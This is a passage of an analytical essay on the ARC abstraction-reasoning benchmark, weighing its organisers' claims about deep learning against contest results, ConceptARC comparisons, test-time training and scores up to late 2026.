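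That lead was small, but it is hard to reconcile with Chollet and colleagues' statement, in the same report, that all the top approaches relied on program search until 2024. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee likewise wrote in February 2024 that the best algorithms used no machine learning at all. Both descriptions fit January 2023, when an ensemble of hand-built programs held the record. By the end of that year's contest, according to Chollet and colleagues' own figures, the record belonged to MindsAI's neural network, which scored 33%. They also name MindsAI as the pioneer of test-time training on ARC that year.

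## What the low scores showed about deep learning and about the test

Chollet and the other organisers of ARC Prize concluded from the low scores that a neural network with fixed weights cannot recombine what it has learned to handle a new task. They also concluded that AI research made little progress towards general intelligence between 2020 and early 2024.

### The organisers' argument

According to Chollet and colleagues, the deep learning of those years could handle new situations only by relating them to situations from training. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%. GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers prompted it directly for the answers. Language models then grew much larger, but the record on the hidden test set rose only from about 20% to 33% by the end of 2023.

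Each of these facts has another possible explanation. GPT-3 had learned mostly from prose, not from coloured grids. The networks of 2020 had very few ARC tasks to learn from, and Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* (2023) that the 800 public tasks were not nearly enough to train even a small network. The organisers can answer that the shortage is deliberate, because Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, and people manage with three demonstration pairs. That defends the test well, but it doesn't show that the networks failed because their weights were fixed, since a network with too little training would fail anyway.

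The record may also have risen slowly because few people were trying to beat it. The first ARCathon attracted 118 teams. The 2024 contest attracted 1,430, after the organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. During its five months the record rose from 33% to 55.5%, a bigger gain than in the previous four years. The leading teams used test-time fine-tuning, which MindsAI already had in 2023.

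Limited computing power is a less convincing explanation for the low scores, at least for 2024. That year, ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard with about 1,000 times the computing budget of the main contest. The best score on that leaderboard was 53.6%, on a different set of tasks.

### Whether the winning programs grasped concepts

Mitchell argued that the best programs of 2020 had not formed concepts, because they only searched through transformations their developers had defined in advance. In Mitchell's sense, a concept extends to endless new cases. For example, "on top of" applies to a cat on a television and to a person at the top of a social hierarchy.

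Wind had a similarly modest view of the winning program. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) quotes Wind as writing, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It also quotes Alejandro de Miquel of the second-place team, who wrote that no team had found a "satisfying, AI-focused solution".

Some of Wind's functions served only one or a few tasks, so the 20.6% score partly measures Wind's own understanding of ARC, not just the core knowledge every solver may start with. Search's lead over neural networks in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about which method is more intelligent.

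Moskvichev and colleagues tested the programs' grasp of concepts directly with ConceptARC, which has ten new tasks for each of 16 concepts and three test inputs for each task, 480 in all. The tasks for a concept vary widely. For sameness, one task requires keeping only the objects with the same shape, another keeping the lines with the same orientation, and another comparing the two halves of a grid. A solver that understands sameness should solve most of these tasks, while one with a routine for matching shapes would solve only some.

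The researchers ran the first- and second-place Kaggle programs and OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the grids as numbers. They compared all three with 415 people recruited online, with at least seven people attempting each test input. The rules allowed three guesses.

| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Weakest concept | Strongest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | Order, 83% | Clean up, 97% |
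| Wind's program | 51% | Copy, 23% | Extend to boundary, 77% |
| Second-place program | 28% | Top and bottom in 3D, 3% | Top and bottom in 2D, 57% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | Extract objects, 3% | Center, 33% |

Moskvichev and colleagues conclude that the programs had not developed the abstractions that ARC is meant to test. The second-place program, for example, could handle "top and bottom" in two dimensions but almost never in three. The evidence against Wind's program is less clear. It solved about half of the test inputs, and the averages don't show whether it failed some variations completely or made scattered mistakes on all of them.

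The mistakes are more informative. One person copied an object into the right place but deleted the original, a slip that suggests they had understood the task. For the same input, Wind's program gave an answer that showed no sign of copying.

The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very easy tasks or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. Even if all 67 had got everything wrong, the average would have been about 78%, still far above the programs' scores.

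GPT-4's score of 19% is low, but it is higher than the organisers' argument implies. The tasks were new and GPT-4's weights were fixed, so on a strict reading of that argument, GPT-4 should have solved almost none. Some of its successes may have come from shortcuts, because in a few tasks the right answer is a copy of the test input.

### What 100 hidden tasks could measure

Wind's program beat the second-place program by only two tasks on the hidden test set but by 23 percentage points on ConceptARC. Moskvichev and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original tasks had concealed the difference. The small number of hidden tasks probably contributed too. If a program can solve 20% of tasks of this kind, the standard error of its score on 100 of them is

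√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Its score could easily fall anywhere between 12% and 28%, depending on which tasks Chollet happened to put in the set. Errors of that size matter for ranking programs, but they cannot close the gap between the programs and people.

The risk of overfitting to the hidden tasks also grew with each contest that reused them. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors had received on the order of 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks by the end of 2024. Overfitting pushes scores up, so the rise from 20.6% to 34% may overstate the real improvement, but overfitting can't explain why the scores were low.

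The most serious doubt about the test comes from the organisers' own analysis of the 2020 entries, which found that 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one team. Chollet and colleagues say that all these teams used some form of brute-force search, although the third-place entry also used decision trees. They accept that a large part of the test was so easy to solve this way that it gave no useful information about progress towards general intelligence.

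The 49% is the share of tasks that at least one team solved, and no ensemble achieved it as a score. Suppose one program solves tasks 1 to 20 and another solves tasks 11 to 30. Together they solve 30 tasks, but an ensemble limited to one answer per task will score 30 only if it picks the right program whenever they disagree. The 913 teams of 2020 could have produced up to 2,739 answers for each test input, but an ensemble could have submitted only three. Voting would help where many teams had found the same answer, but it would tend to discard a correct answer that only one team had found. The share of tasks solved by at least one team also grows as more teams enter, even if they add only lucky guesses.

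Chollet and colleagues blur this distinction when they write elsewhere in their report that an ensemble of all the entries "could achieve 49%", since the best ensembles of 2023 reached only about 31%.

A real score from 2024 supports the same objection without this problem. Agnis Liukis, competing as alijs, reached 40% on the hidden test set with a single brute-force program, so at least two-fifths of the tasks could be solved without general intelligence. But this weakness in the test does not explain the poor results of the neural networks of 2020, which had the same easy tasks available and still scored 1% or less.

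### Fixed networks after 2023

Later results allow a better test of the claim about fixed weights because they include the same network used in different ways. The semi-private set in the table is the 100 other unpublished ARC tasks. ARC Prize uses it for commercial models, which run on their owners' servers and could leak the tasks. The score for OpenAI's o3 comes from a comparison of methods in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), and all the other scores come from Chollet and colleagues.

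| Solver, 2024 | Score | Test set | Weights during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 5% | Semi-private | Fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly | 14% | Semi-private | Fixed |
| GPT-4o writing programs | 43% | Semi-private | Fixed |
| o3 | 87.5% | Semi-private | Fixed |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | Hidden test set | Adjusted for the test tasks |
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Hidden test set | Adjusted for the test tasks |

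The two GPT-4o results are the most informative. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the demonstration pairs, and sent the most promising ones back to it for debugging. GPT-4o scored 43% this way and 5% when tested directly, although the network was the same. A small part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the direct test allowed only one answer.

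The search depended on the network to write good programs, because running the programs could only reject bad ones. A program that solves an unfamiliar task is a new combination of familiar operations, so a network with fixed weights can recombine what it has learned, provided that it can make many attempts and check them.

OpenAI's o3 did something comparable without an external search. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before answering, without changing its weights. On 6 December 2024, ARC Prize published a report in which the organisers argued that the unclaimed $600,000 was strong evidence that no solution existed yet. Two weeks later, ARC Prize announced o3's result. The model could not have claimed the prize, which required 85% on the hidden test set within the contest's computing limits and without internet access, but its score showed that the tasks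 were within reach of a language model.

Chollet and colleagues could reply that long reasoning and program search are ways of adapting at test time, which they had said was missing. They also predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis and related kinds of search within one or two years. On this reading, their argument applies only to networks that must answer immediately. Even then, their 11% ceiling for such networks is too low, since their own results include a score of 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

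*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system entered in the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original corpus. It used an open language model to run several agents that wrote and tested programs for each task, and it scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder also entered the contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In that contest, the agents learned only by keeping notes and scripts in files, with no training on the test games, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

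The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and 70.3% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

### Deep learning as a whole

In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)", which *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes. But he also suggested that neural networks could guide a program search by picking out the combinations worth trying, so he did not go as far as claiming that deep learning is the wrong tool for ARC.

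Cole and Osman argue that critics have judged deep learning by the network alone, when the method also includes the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. The optimiser finds useful abstractions during training, so they keep it running when the network is given a new task. They also think that ARC tasks depend more on perception than on calculation, since people can usually draw the answer much faster than they could write a program for it. Their final system scored 58% on the hidden test set, the highest score at the time.

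The organisers agree with Cole and Osman on most of the facts. Both groups report low scores for networks that answer without further training and much higher scores for networks that train on each task. Chollet and colleagues treat this test-time training as a departure from classical deep learning, while Cole and Osman see it as deep learning applied properly. The low scores of 2020 fit either description. They are evidence about using neural networks without further training on each task, an approach most researchers then took for granted.

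Liao and Gu took test-time learning to an extreme with CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains for about 20 minutes on the one task it is trying to solve, and it solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the whole task, on the principle that the simplest account of the known grids will also give the right answer for the missing one. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into a full set of grids. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to reduce

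KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy.

The first term measures how much information z has to carry about the task. The second measures how badly the network predicts the known grids. The missing output does not count towards the second term, so the network can fill it in whatever way follows from the rest. One task involves colouring boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, z contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

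Liao and Gu designed the network by hand, using the training tasks as a guide. For example, it treats rotated and recoloured versions of a task alike and has a built-in operation that shifts a grid by one cell. A standard image network, also trained on one task at a time, solved only 0.75% of tasks. The difference comes from the design, the compression method or both, so CompressARC is open to some of the same criticism as Wind's functions. Its 20% is also not directly comparable with Wind's 20.6%, which was on the hidden test set. On the public evaluation tasks, Wind's program solved 40% with three answers per test input, while CompressARC had two.

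In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small general-purpose network from scratch on the public tasks, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers. It solved 44% of the evaluation tasks after an hour and a half on one graphics card. Contrary to what Mitchell had supposed, the public tasks were enough to train a small network, as long as it could also learn from the demonstration pairs of the tasks it had to solve.

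### The scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-1, the original corpus, no longer separates the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on it. All three may be failing the same one or two test inputs. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%. These scores are probably from the semi-private sets, which ARC Prize normally uses for commercial models. Developers have had seven years to train on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and on others made to resemble them, so a high score on it is now weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

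Leaked tasks are less likely to explain the 2026 contest results, because the programs ran offline on a private set. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Search without neural networks has fallen far behind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their program, which uses no networks, solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks. Combined with the winning network from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

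Like the 49% from 2020, these scores need care when compared with human performance. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 100% often quoted as the human score on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried each task solved some part of it. The figure does not measure how well any one person did.
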